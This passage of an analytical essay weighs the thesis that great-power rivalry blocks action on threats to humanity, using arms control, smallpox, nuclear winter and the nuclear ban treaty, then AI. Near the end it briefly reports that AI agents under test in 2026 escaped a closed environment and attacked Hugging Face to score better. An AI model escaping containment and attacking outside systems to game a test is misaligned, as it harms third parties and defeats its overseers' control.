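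Belfield's example required more of the superpowers, because they had to limit their own weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The two sides signed the treaty eighteen days after President Nixon announced the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships unloaded cargo. But missile defences were expensive and did not work well, so limiting them was a fairly small sacrifice.

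### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev come closer to a counterexample to P3, because both spoke of nuclear weapons as a danger to everyone. At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, when the Soviet arsenal was at its peak of about 40,000 warheads and the United States had about 23,000.

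Gorbachev arrived with a proposal to halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. Over two days the sides moved towards a ceiling for each side of 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. By the last session the Americans were offering to scrap all ballistic missiles within ten years, and Gorbachev wanted to include every long-range nuclear weapon. Reagan said he would be content to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev agreed.

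The deal then collapsed over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. Gorbachev insisted that tests of its space-based parts stay in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Reagan saw the shield as a way to protect people from nuclear weapons, and he offered to share it. Gorbachev doubted that any American government would hand over such technology, and he feared that a shield would let the United States attack without facing retaliation. Both leaders wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they failed partly because neither could rely on the other's intentions, which is the sort of failure the tendency reading predicts.

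In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying a deal on medium-range missiles to the shield. On 8 December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let inspectors from the other side watch. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. These missiles carried only a few per cent of the two countries' nuclear warheads, and each side could remove and keep those warheads. Still, the superpowers had abolished a class of their own modern missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Trager's rule about the powerful.

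When Gorbachev signed, the Soviet Union still controlled Eastern Europe. The Berlin Wall did not fall until November 1989, and the Soviet state lasted until December 1991. Soviet leaders' beliefs, which the country's scientists helped to shape, had changed before the distribution of power visibly did.

A realist would answer that the Soviet economy was already failing and Gorbachev needed to spend less on the rivalry. That was probably part of the reason, but his predecessors faced much the same stagnation and responded differently. In November 1983, under Yuri Andropov, the Soviet delegation walked out of talks on these missiles when new American ones began to arrive in West Germany. Economic weakness gave Soviet leaders a reason to change policy but did not determine which policy they chose.

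This sequence fits the conditional reading well, but a historian can nearly always find some change in beliefs before a treaty. A harder test would be a case in which leaders held the right beliefs and still failed to reach an agreement, as may have happened at Reykjavik.

### Were they still rivals?

Defenders of the guarantee reading can reply that these treaties were made when tensions had eased. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed the hotline agreement and the partial test ban of 1963, and by 1987 the Cold War was nearing its end. Perhaps the superpowers cooperated because they had temporarily stopped being serious rivals.

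This could be true, but it needs evidence other than the treaties. If a historian calls 1987 a thaw because of the INF Treaty, and then explains the treaty by the thaw, no event could count against the thesis. Any agreement between rivals would be taken as proof that they were no longer rivals. Sears's version is open to this circular reasoning because he asks whether great powers are rivals over the particular danger, and two states that have just agreed to scrap their missiles are, in one sense, no longer rivals over those missiles.

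An independent measure of rivalry would exclude agreements about the danger in question. It could combine military spending directed at the other state, support for opposite sides in wars, and the number of threats and clashes between the two, which political scientists already count for many pairs of states. Internal government assessments would also help, since leaders may be friendlier in public than in private. Researchers would have to set each factor's weight and the threshold for rivalry before looking at the outcomes, and measure rivalry before negotiations began, since a treaty can improve relations.

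By this standard the rivalry was still intense in the autumn of 1986. About 100,000 Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and in September their opponents began firing American Stinger missiles at Soviet aircraft. The United States was spending about six per cent of its national income on defence, close to its highest share since the Vietnam War, and it expelled dozens of Soviet diplomats in the weeks around the Reykjavik summit. The Geneva summit was a sign of better relations, so a careful index might show some improvement since 1983, but it would hardly show that the rivalry was over.

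The guarantee reading therefore fails, unless its defenders define rivalry by the outcome. The tendency reading has more support, since the superpowers added weapons for most of the Cold War. But it also needs a comparison with periods when the great powers got along, and there are few of those. The most obvious is the 1990s, when the United States and Russia made deep cuts after the Soviet collapse but still kept thousands of warheads each. Lewis-Jones attributes nuclear powers' reluctance to disarm partly to their need for a stable identity, which remains after a rival is gone. If he is right, rivalry explains less of the record than P3 suggests.

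### Speech and power

The charge of determinism also points to a tension in Sears's theory. In securitization theory, what people say makes something a security issue. But Sears's first condition is the distribution of power, which speech cannot change quickly. If the distribution of power determines which framing wins, he could have explained the outcome without securitization. If speech determines it, it is unclear why rivalry should lead to the same failure so often.

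Rivalry need not settle the outcome if we treat power as making certain claims easier to believe. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's 1998 book allowed for this with its "facilitating conditions", such as the speaker's authority and the nature of the alleged threat. An official's warning about a neighbour is easier to believe when the neighbour's tanks are near the border. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells similarly describe institutions, ideology and geopolitics as shaping how Americans frame AI. On this view, rivalry gives the national security framing an advantage, but a persuasive speaker or a change of leader can overcome it.

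That rescues the theory from contradiction but makes it less precise, since nobody has said how large the head start is. Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that responses to global threats are weak because the international system is centred on states. This may explain why such responses are weak in general, but it can't explain why the missile talks broke down in 1983 and succeeded in 1987, since the system was centred on states in both years.

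People who apply the thesis to AI often accept that governments can choose how to frame AI at first, but think they have little choice afterwards. Futerman argued roughly this, and Leicht says that securitization is irreversible because secrecy, defence contracts and military budgets are hard to undo. The INF Treaty is some evidence against that. The American and Soviet governments had treated nuclear weapons as a matter of national survival for forty years, yet their leaders came to speak of a shared danger and acted on it. But Leicht is right about the institutions, since the treaty did not abolish the secrecy or the contractors.

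### When belief in rivalry creates it

A theory about rival governments can change what they do. Grace Werner (2024) describes one way this might happen with AI in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. Werner writes that American companies and investors present AI as a contest that one country will win for good. They are addressing Washington, but Chinese leaders can hear them too. If those leaders accept the premise, they have good reason to speed up their own AI development or to try to stop everybody, for instance by disrupting the supply of advanced chips. American hawks can then point to China's behaviour as proof that they were right.

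Her evidence for this loop is mixed. She cites American export controls on chip technology, Chinese restrictions on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a Chinese semiconductor fund of $47.5 billion announced in May 2024. These look like retaliation and counter-retaliation. But she also says the fund was the third round of such investment in a decade, so China might well have created it without any talk of superintelligence.

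More than two years later, the prophecy had come only partly true. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that the story of a race has taken hold in the United States, but that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race and concludes that American-linked actors constructed almost all of this story. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, which is odd behaviour for a government in an all-out race. They still warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. Their evidence counts against the guarantee reading and suggests that talk of a race has so far had less effect than its critics fear. Public behaviour is an imperfect guide, though, because a government racing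 in secret would try to hide it.

Belief in the rivalry thesis could do similar damage by discouraging people from trying. Leicht observes that people working on policy have drifted from asking whether national security agencies should take over AI to asking how best to arrange it. Some people, such as defence contractors, predict the takeover because they would gain from it, and many others adapt to what they think is coming, whether or not they want it. If diplomats likewise conclude that no agreement is possible and never propose one, the absence of agreements will look like further evidence for the thesis.

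To see when this worry applies, consider again the leader for whom the risk of catastrophe is ten per cent if neither state holds back, nine if one does and one if both do. Suppose she considers the disadvantages of holding back as bad as three extra percentage points of risk. Holding back lowers the risk by only one point if the rival presses on, which is too little to justify it, but by eight points if the rival also holds back, which is enough. If she thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, she can expect holding back to lower the risk by 1 + 7*p* points. She should therefore hold back whenever *p* is above two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent.

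If the rival's leader reasons in the same way, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. If an expert persuades both leaders that *p* is close to zero, both will race, and each will see the other confirm the prediction. "Rivals nearly always fail" and "rivals always fail" are almost the same forecast, but they can be very different advice, because only the second implies that trying is pointless.

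But her belief about what the rival will do matters only when she would lose between one and eight points by holding back. Below one point she would hold back whatever she expected from the rival, and above eight she would press on even if she trusted it completely. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence would give its owner lasting power over everyone else will put that loss very high. Greater optimism about China would change nothing for them, so the argument has to be about whether superintelligence would really give its owner such power.

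None of this shows that the thesis is false, since a discouraging claim can be true. A warning can also prevent what it predicts, and Sears presumably hoped his account of failure would do so. Misplaced confidence is dangerous too. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while already running a secret programme. A leader who thinks the chance of the rival's restraint is 40 per cent, when it is really 5 per cent, will hold back while the rival probably does not.

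## Whether the cases support the thesis

How much restraint a leader should expect from a rival depends partly on how often rivals have shown it. Sears's main evidence on this is his set of cases. He studied three in depth: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and artificial intelligence (from 2014). Futerman's summary of the dissertation lists these and seven others: nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole, nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war), global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss.

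Futerman counts four of the ten cases as successes or partial successes: ozone, nuclear winter, non-proliferation and biological weapons. Belfield describes the coding similarly but leaves out ozone. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, however, hold that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has failed so far, while two of Sears's four partial successes concern nuclear weapons.

Belfield's doubts about individual cases are addressed to Sears by name. The other objections below are standard points about method, applied to him here.

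### Choosing cases by how they ended

Someone who studies only failures to protect humanity, and finds great-power rivalry in each, learns little about whether rivalry caused them, because it may have been just as common in the successes. Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. A researcher who wants to know why restaurants close would make the same mistake if she visited only restaurants that had closed. She might find that ninety out of a hundred paid high rent, but ninety per cent of those that stayed open may pay high rent too.

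This charge largely doesn't apply to Sears's wider list, which includes four partial successes. It applies to his three detailed studies only if the Biological Weapons Convention was a failure, because otherwise they include both outcomes. But the best defence of Sears on that case is that the Soviet Union only pretended to accept the treaty, which makes it a failure. All three studies then show failure, or at least no success yet, and the charge applies in full.

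Uchaev and Kvartalnov think scholars of securitization have the opposite habit of generally neglecting unsuccessful attempts. They respond by studying two of them, atomic energy in the 1940s and climate cooperation from 1987 to 1992. Because they study only failures, the restaurant problem applies to their work too. Their climate case is still useful because the Cold War ended during it. Rivalry between the superpowers fell steeply, but by their account the attempt failed anyway.

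### Few cases, and related ones

Ten cases are too few to separate causes that occur together. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Zaidi and Dafoe, attributes the loss of support for international control of atomic energy to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. All four were present in 1946. Historians can argue about which mattered most, but this case alone can't show what would have happened without the tension if the other three had remained.

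The cases also influenced one another, so they amount to fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so the list covers only six dangers. The superpowers turned to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons after failing to agree that nobody should have them. The campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons grew partly out of anger that the nuclear powers had not disarmed as the Non-Proliferation Treaty required. Paul Crutzen, a chemist who had shown how certain gases destroy ozone, co-wrote the 1982 paper that set off research on nuclear winter. Climate negotiators later borrowed the format of the ozone agreements, a general convention followed by binding limits. A single precedent, or a small group of scientists, may therefore lie behind several of the outcomes.

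### Counting an unfinished case

Sears counted the attempt to treat AI as a threat to all humanity as a failure while it was still under way. Counting unfinished attempts as failures would make almost any effort look ineffective. He defended his dissertation in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By his dating, the case was then eight years old.

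Two of the cases Sears counts as partial successes would have looked like failures after eight years. Ireland first proposed at the United Nations in 1958 that states agree to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the treaty came in 1968. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. Sears could fairly say in 2022 that the great powers had not agreed on AI, but it was too early to call that a failure. Efforts on the climate emergency and biodiversity loss were also unfinished, so three of the six failures on his list were still undecided.

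A defender of the thesis could reply that delay is a kind of failure when the danger is growing, and that an agreement on AI after a loss of control would be worthless. This is a good reason to worry about delay, but it changes the predicted outcome from "no agreement" to "no agreement in time", and nobody knows when it would be too late.

### The ten cases by date

If rivalry prevents action on threats to humanity, successes should be rarer when rivalry is intense. The table rates rivalry by the general state of relations between the leading powers, so that a case's outcome does not affect its rating. The rivalry ratings are this report's own, and so are the dates, except for Sears's three main cases. The outcomes follow Futerman and Belfield.

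| Case | Dates | Rivalry, by era | Rivalry, by phase | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy | 1942–46 | Lower (allies until 1945) | Tense by 1946 | Failure |
| Nuclear proliferation | 1958–68 | High (Cold War) | Calmer after 1963 | Partial success |
| Biological weapons | 1968–72 | High (Cold War) | Calmer (détente) | Partial success |
| Nuclear winter | 1983–87 | High (Cold War) | Tense in 1983 | Partial success |
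| Ozone hole | 1985–87 | High (Cold War) | Calmer | Partial success |
| Global warming | 1988–97 | Lower | Calmer | Failure |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | 2013–17 | High (renewed rivalry) | Tense | Failure |
| Artificial intelligence | 2014– | High (renewed rivalry) | Tense | No agreement by 2022 |
| Climate emergency | 2018– | High (renewed rivalry) | Tense | No agreement by 2022 |
| Biodiversity loss | 2019– | High (renewed rivalry) | Tense | No agreement by 2022 |

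The pattern across eras is the opposite of what the thesis predicts. All four partial successes came during the Cold War, while climate policy stalled in the 1990s, when the great powers got on better than at any time since 1945. Four of the eight high-rivalry cases succeeded at least partly, and neither of the other two cases did.

But the Cold War was not equally tense throughout. The pattern changes if we rate its phases separately and count the years after the 1963 test ban, the détente of the early 1970s and the Gorbachev years as calmer. Three of the four calmer cases are then partial successes, compared with one of the six tense ones, which would persuade anyone who already believed the thesis.

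It could also easily be luck. Suppose rivalry made no difference and the four successes fell at random among the ten cases. There are 210 ways to place them, and in 25 of those at least three land in the four calmer cases, which is a chance of 12 per cent. Small changes in the coding move that figure a great deal:

| Coding | Successes in calmer cases | Successes in tense cases | Chance of a result at least this good for the thesis by luck |
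|---|---|---|---|
| By era | 0 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 100% |
| By phase | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 12% |
| By phase, with nuclear winter rated by its last year | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2% |
| By phase, with non-proliferation rated tense because of Vietnam | 2 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 33% |
| By phase, without the three unfinished cases | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 37% |

Each of these choices is defensible, and a researcher who knows the outcomes will be tempted to choose the one that suits her argument. The dates are also debatable. The biodiversity case, for example, could be dated from the United Nations convention of 1992 instead of the warnings of 2019. Calculating percentages also assumes that the cases are independent, which they are not. The record is compatible with the thesis but gives it little support by itself.

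### Cases that are not on the list

Critics can add cases in which rivals cooperated, and the eradication of smallpox is probably the most impressive. The more severe form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) that its members eradicate the disease worldwide. The Soviet Union had recently returned to the organization after a boycott of several years. It had eliminated smallpox at home in the 1930s, but travellers kept bringing it back across the Asian borders, so its government had a national interest in the plan. Zhdanov also argued that eradication would cost less than vaccinating people forever.

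The assembly adopted the goal in 1959 and then gave it hardly any money. The organization was concentrating on malaria, a campaign the United States favoured. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson committed the United States to fighting smallpox in West and Central Africa, and the next year the assembly narrowly approved a budget of about $2.4 million a year for an intensified programme. The programme began in 1967 under an American, Donald Henderson, when smallpox was still established in about thirty countries and killing perhaps two million people a year.

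The smallpox programme at first relied on vaccinating whole populations. In Nigeria, an American team short of vaccine looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each patient. This worked so well that it became the main method elsewhere. A cheap forked needle made the vaccine go several times further. The Soviet Union gave well over a billion doses, and American and Soviet specialists worked in the same campaign while their governments backed opposite sides in Vietnam. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, five months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

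The Antarctic Treaty is a smaller example. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in December 1959. They banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, set aside their territorial disputes, and allowed one another's observers to inspect any station at any time. At the time, Soviet leaders were rejecting similar inspections at home, where they had far more to hide.

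These agreements show that intense rivals can cooperate for years. Whether they count against Sears depends on whether anyone presented the danger as a threat to humanity's survival, because his theory covers only such attempts. When the American financier Bernard Baruch introduced his country's plan for atomic energy in June 1946, he told the United Nations, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones). Nobody needed to talk like that about smallpox, which people had lived with for thousands of years, and Zhdanov's case was about suffering and expense. The Antarctic Treaty invokes "the interest of all mankind", but that is a much weaker claim than survival, and a war over Antarctica would not have ended the human race.

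So both cases fall outside the theory, and a defender of Sears may set them aside. But if governments deal with some shared dangers before anyone has to call them threats to survival, the dangers that people do describe that way will tend to be harder to solve. Looking only at those will make rivals seem to fail more often than they do. Smallpox also shows that action sometimes doesn't require a humanity framing, so it is less clear that the defeat of such a framing is what prevents action.

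Smallpox is a poor model for a technology that promises an advantage over rivals, since the superpowers lost little by ending it. The Soviet military did have an interest in the virus, however, and prepared to use it in war even as the Soviet Union led the eradication campaign. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, said that the country had been producing smallpox as a weapon by the ton. The virus is more useful as a weapon once people have stopped being vaccinated against it.

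Belfield's example of anti-ballistic missiles fits the theory better, because the 1972 treaty starts from the premise that nuclear war would devastate all mankind. If cases are classified by era, the treaty is another success under high rivalry, which counts against the thesis. If they are classified by phase, it falls under détente and supports the thesis, because adding it to the table lowers the probability of getting the pattern by luck from 12 to about 7 per cent.

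Some cases that Sears left out would have supported his thesis more clearly. He told Belfield that COVID-19 was testing assumptions about how durable societies are, but the pandemic is not among his ten cases. In March 2020 the UN secretary-general said the disease threatened all of humanity. The Security Council then took until July to pass a resolution calling for ceasefires, largely because China and the United States could not agree on whether to mention the WHO. This is very close to what the thesis predicts.

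### What a case study can establish

Sears's defenders have a good answer to much of this. A case study can trace how a cause works without estimating how often it operates. If the archives show that officials accepted a plan for restraint, then rejected it because they came to fear that a rival would exploit it, the historian has learned from a single case how rivalry can defeat such a plan.

This is a serious test, because the archives can also contradict the theory. The evidence on atomic energy is mixed. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz reports, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent, which is the step Sears's account needs. But the post *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, describes President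 Truman as only half persuaded of the danger and says that Stalin seems never to have considered international control. If so, the two framings competed in Washington but hardly at all in Moscow, and it would be a stretch to say that rivalry defeated the humanity framing in Moscow.

Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarizes them, contrast 1946 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from third parties. The superpowers were still rivals, but the balance of power between them had changed. This supports Sears's first condition, a stable distribution of power, much better than it supports the shorter claim that rivalry brings failure.

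However, the defence does not extend to P3. Both P3 and Sears's description of failure as "recurrent" are claims about frequency, which cannot be established without a fair sample of successes, however many failures are well traced.

P5 raises a similar problem for AI. Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers concepts and warnings, and because they can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. She is right about that use of history. But predicting that states will fail on AI because they failed on atomic energy requires the two cases to be alike in whatever caused the failure.

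### A better test

A better test would start with a list of dangers chosen without regard to how they turned out. Researchers could draw the list from governments' annual speeches at the United Nations General Assembly, including every danger that several governments called a threat to human survival, even those now forgotten. One group of coders would then rate the rivalry in each year using independent indicators such as military spending. A second group, who had not seen those ratings, would record which framing prevailed among leaders, whether the great powers agreed on a measure, and whether the danger fell. AI would be included as a case still in progress.

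Even then, comparing one danger with another would not settle much. Suppose the thesis is true and the effect is large, so that states succeed 60 per cent of the time in calm periods and 20 per cent of the time in tense ones. A researcher would need about 23 independent cases of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, and there have not been 46 independent threats to humanity.

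Following the same danger from year to year as rivalry rises and falls would be more practical. This would hold constant much of what makes dangers hard to compare, such as how costly they are to reduce and how useful they are in war. Hatz describes a study with a related design, in which Ding (2024) compared American attempts, including failed ones, to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how far the two sides trusted each other. To test Sears's thesis, a researcher would check whether leaders moved towards the national security framing soon after relations worsened, and whether restraint weakened after that. If restraint weakened first, or just as often in calm years, that would count against P3.

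## Scientists, companies and smaller states

P1 is the claim that only great powers can act for humanity. A standard objection to theories built around powerful states is that scientists, campaigners, companies and small countries also affect events. Sears allowed for some of this by making domestic actors one of his three conditions. A physicist who persuades a president, for example, fits his theory easily. But in his account such people matter only through their influence on a great power.

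It would count against Sears's argument if a danger decreased without any great power changing its policy. Sears would also need to explain influence from abroad, such as a foreign scientist changing a government's mind, because it does not come from a domestic actor.

### Scientists and the bomb

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of epistemic communities in 1992. These are groups of recognized experts in a subject that policy makers need to understand. Their members agree on what causes a problem, how to tell good evidence from bad, and what ought to be done. Haas thought these groups matter most when a problem is new and officials do not yet know what their country's interests are.

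The physicists who built the atomic bomb had the expertise but soon lost their influence. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, so that international control might be possible. That September the two leaders agreed instead to have Bohr watched in case he leaked secrets to the Russians. After the war the scientists lobbied Congress and helped win civilian control of atomic energy at home. J. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the work on the plan that Baruch altered and took to the United Nations. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers under Oppenheimer recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and in 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

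By then the government owned the laboratories, the uranium and the secrets, so it could do without any particular physicist. The scientists also disagreed about the hydrogen bomb, which Edward Teller and others wanted to build. They had hardly any contact with Soviet colleagues, who could not have campaigned in public anyway.

Later scientists built some of those contacts. In July 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto against nuclear war, 22 scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. American and Soviet scientists went on to talk regularly in private at the Pugwash conferences. None of them could negotiate for a government, so they could more easily try out ideas that no government had to defend. In September 1962, participants from both countries proposed sealed automatic stations to detect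 underground nuclear tests with fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections, and the ban they signed in 1963 left underground testing legal.

Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) describes a larger success. Around 1960, a group of American strategists and scientists, many of them at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, developed a new argument for arms control. They said that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, and that missile defences could make such a war more likely because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's shield. Members of the group joined the Kennedy administration and put the argument to Soviet scientists, partly through Pugwash. Soviet leaders did not accept it at first. When the American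 defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained it to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In Adler's view, the Americans made the treaty possible by spreading their ideas about arms control.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) explains why scientists on the Soviet side of these exchanges succeeded at some times and not others. In the centralized Soviet system they had trouble reaching the leader, but policy could change quickly once they did. American scientists could reach officials and members of Congress more easily, but so could their opponents. Under Gorbachev, the physicists Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev argued that the Soviet Union could counter Reagan's missile shield cheaply and did not need one of its own. In February 1987 Andrei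 Sakharov, recently back from internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that cuts in missiles should not wait for a deal on the shield. Gorbachev separated the two issues about two weeks later. The timing suggests that Sakharov may have influenced him, but Gorbachev was hearing similar advice from others.

If Adler and Evangelista are right, Sears's condition is too narrow, because American scientists helped to change Soviet minds. His larger point still holds, since the scientists worked by persuading the two superpowers. They also asked for much less than the atomic scientists Bohr and Oppenheimer, who had wanted governments to hand the most dangerous work to an international authority. Adler's experts offered each government a way to be safer while keeping thousands of weapons, and Meselson's advice on biological weapons also appealed to American security. Experts seem to do better when their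 proposal suits a state that expects the rivalry to continue.

### Nuclear winter

Research on nuclear winter is a harder test of expert influence because the scientists made a much larger claim on behalf of humanity. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published their calculations in *Science*. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, where rain could not quickly wash it out, and would block sunlight and cool the land below. They estimated that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C after a war of several thousand megatons, and that even 100 megatons exploded over cities might bring months of freezing weather.

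If this was right, a country that destroyed its enemy without suffering a single explosion could still starve. A government that cared only about its own citizens would have the same reason to avoid nuclear war as one that cared about humanity. The two framings that P2 treats as competitors would lead to the same policy, at least on whether to fight such a war.

Sagan described the findings in a Sunday newspaper magazine on 30 October 1983, before the journal published them. A conference in Washington then presented them and included a discussion by satellite with scientists in Moscow. Vladimir Aleksandrov ran a climate model at the Soviet Academy of Sciences and also found severe cooling. Critics accused Sagan of campaigning on uncertain results. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model and found milder effects, which they likened to autumn. Leaders in the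 1980s had to judge a finding that experts still disputed. Climate scientists have since revived the concern with newer models, which suggest that the cooling could last for years and cause famine.

Both leaders mentioned nuclear winter. In a newspaper interview in February 1985, Reagan compared it to a volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July, but he had dreaded nuclear war long before that. The Pentagon's report to Congress the next month took the possibility of nuclear winter seriously but argued that it strengthened the case for existing policy, including the missile shield. The Pentagon could therefore treat the new danger as a matter of national security without changing its policy.

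The evidence of influence is somewhat better on the Soviet side. Velikhov discussed the research with American scientists in Washington in December 1983 and later advised Gorbachev, so he could take the finding directly to the Soviet leader. In an interview in 2000 Gorbachev called it "a great stimulus", but he was speaking long afterwards and had good reason to remember himself as acting for humanity. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 and the cost of the arms race also pushed him in the same direction. A document from the time showing that a leader changed a negotiating position because of the climate research would be more convincing.

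I think nuclear winter gave two leaders who already feared nuclear war another reason to fear it. That is a modest result for a case that Futerman and Belfield count as a partial success. Counting it as a failure would strengthen the rivalry thesis. When the ten cases are rated by phase, it is the only success in a tense period, and reclassifying it lowers the probability of getting the pattern by chance from 12 to about 3 per cent.

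### A ban without the nuclear powers

Smaller states went ahead without the great powers on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the text at the United Nations. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and 73 states had joined by the end of 2024. Members may not make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on their territory. Vaughan (2024) describes the treaty in *Post-nuclear worldmaking and counter-hegemony* as the first binding international treaty to ban possession of nuclear weapons.

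The states and campaigners behind the treaty banning nuclear weapons talked about what the explosions would do to people and the lack of any adequate medical response. They avoided arguing about deterrence, where the nuclear powers had the advantage of expertise and secrecy. Vaughan recounts that they also used the United Nations and Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings, institutions the nuclear powers had helped to build, to win support for a ban those powers opposed. Some campaigners have pressed banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons.

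The United States, Britain and France announced in 2017 that they would never join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and in 2020 the American government urged states that had ratified it to withdraw. They would have had little reason to oppose the treaty so actively if smaller states had no influence. But no nuclear-armed state has joined, and none has dismantled a warhead because of the treaty. China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025.

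Supporters can answer that a ban may work slowly, by making a weapon disreputable. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines had some of this effect on the United States, which never joined but almost entirely stopped using them. Rivalry has since weakened that example. In 2024 the United States agreed to send such mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Vaughan thinks that depending on existing institutions has also made the disarmament movement too cautious about imagining a world without nuclear weapons. A bolder vision might attract more supporters, but the nine nuclear-armed states would still have to give up their weapons.

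A small state has more leverage if it controls something the great powers need. For AI, the clearest case is the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019, but under American pressure, which is close to what Sears would expect.

### Companies that own the technology

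P1 looks weakest when applied to private companies, which build the most advanced AI. If superintelligence could destroy humanity, a company that built it would meet every part of Sears's definition of a great power except being a state. A company could also decide not to build superintelligence, and it would need no treaty or permission to do so. The physicists of 1945 had no such choice, because the government would have kept the bomb even if they had all resigned.

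In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score better on the test. AI companies and their employees then began publicly discussing a slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training and suggested that society might need time to prepare for new capabilities.

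On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 signatories that day, 867 of them by name. According to Willison (2026), there were 1,324 by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed too.

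In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. They argued that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company and offered to help with government-led work.

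The signatories resemble an epistemic community in that they share expertise, a diagnosis and a request. They largely conceded P1 by taking that request to a great power. Like the scientists who proposed sealed seismic stations, they wanted tools that would let rivals restrain themselves without trusting one another.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. The other was his fear that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models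 then were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones.

He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the sort of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
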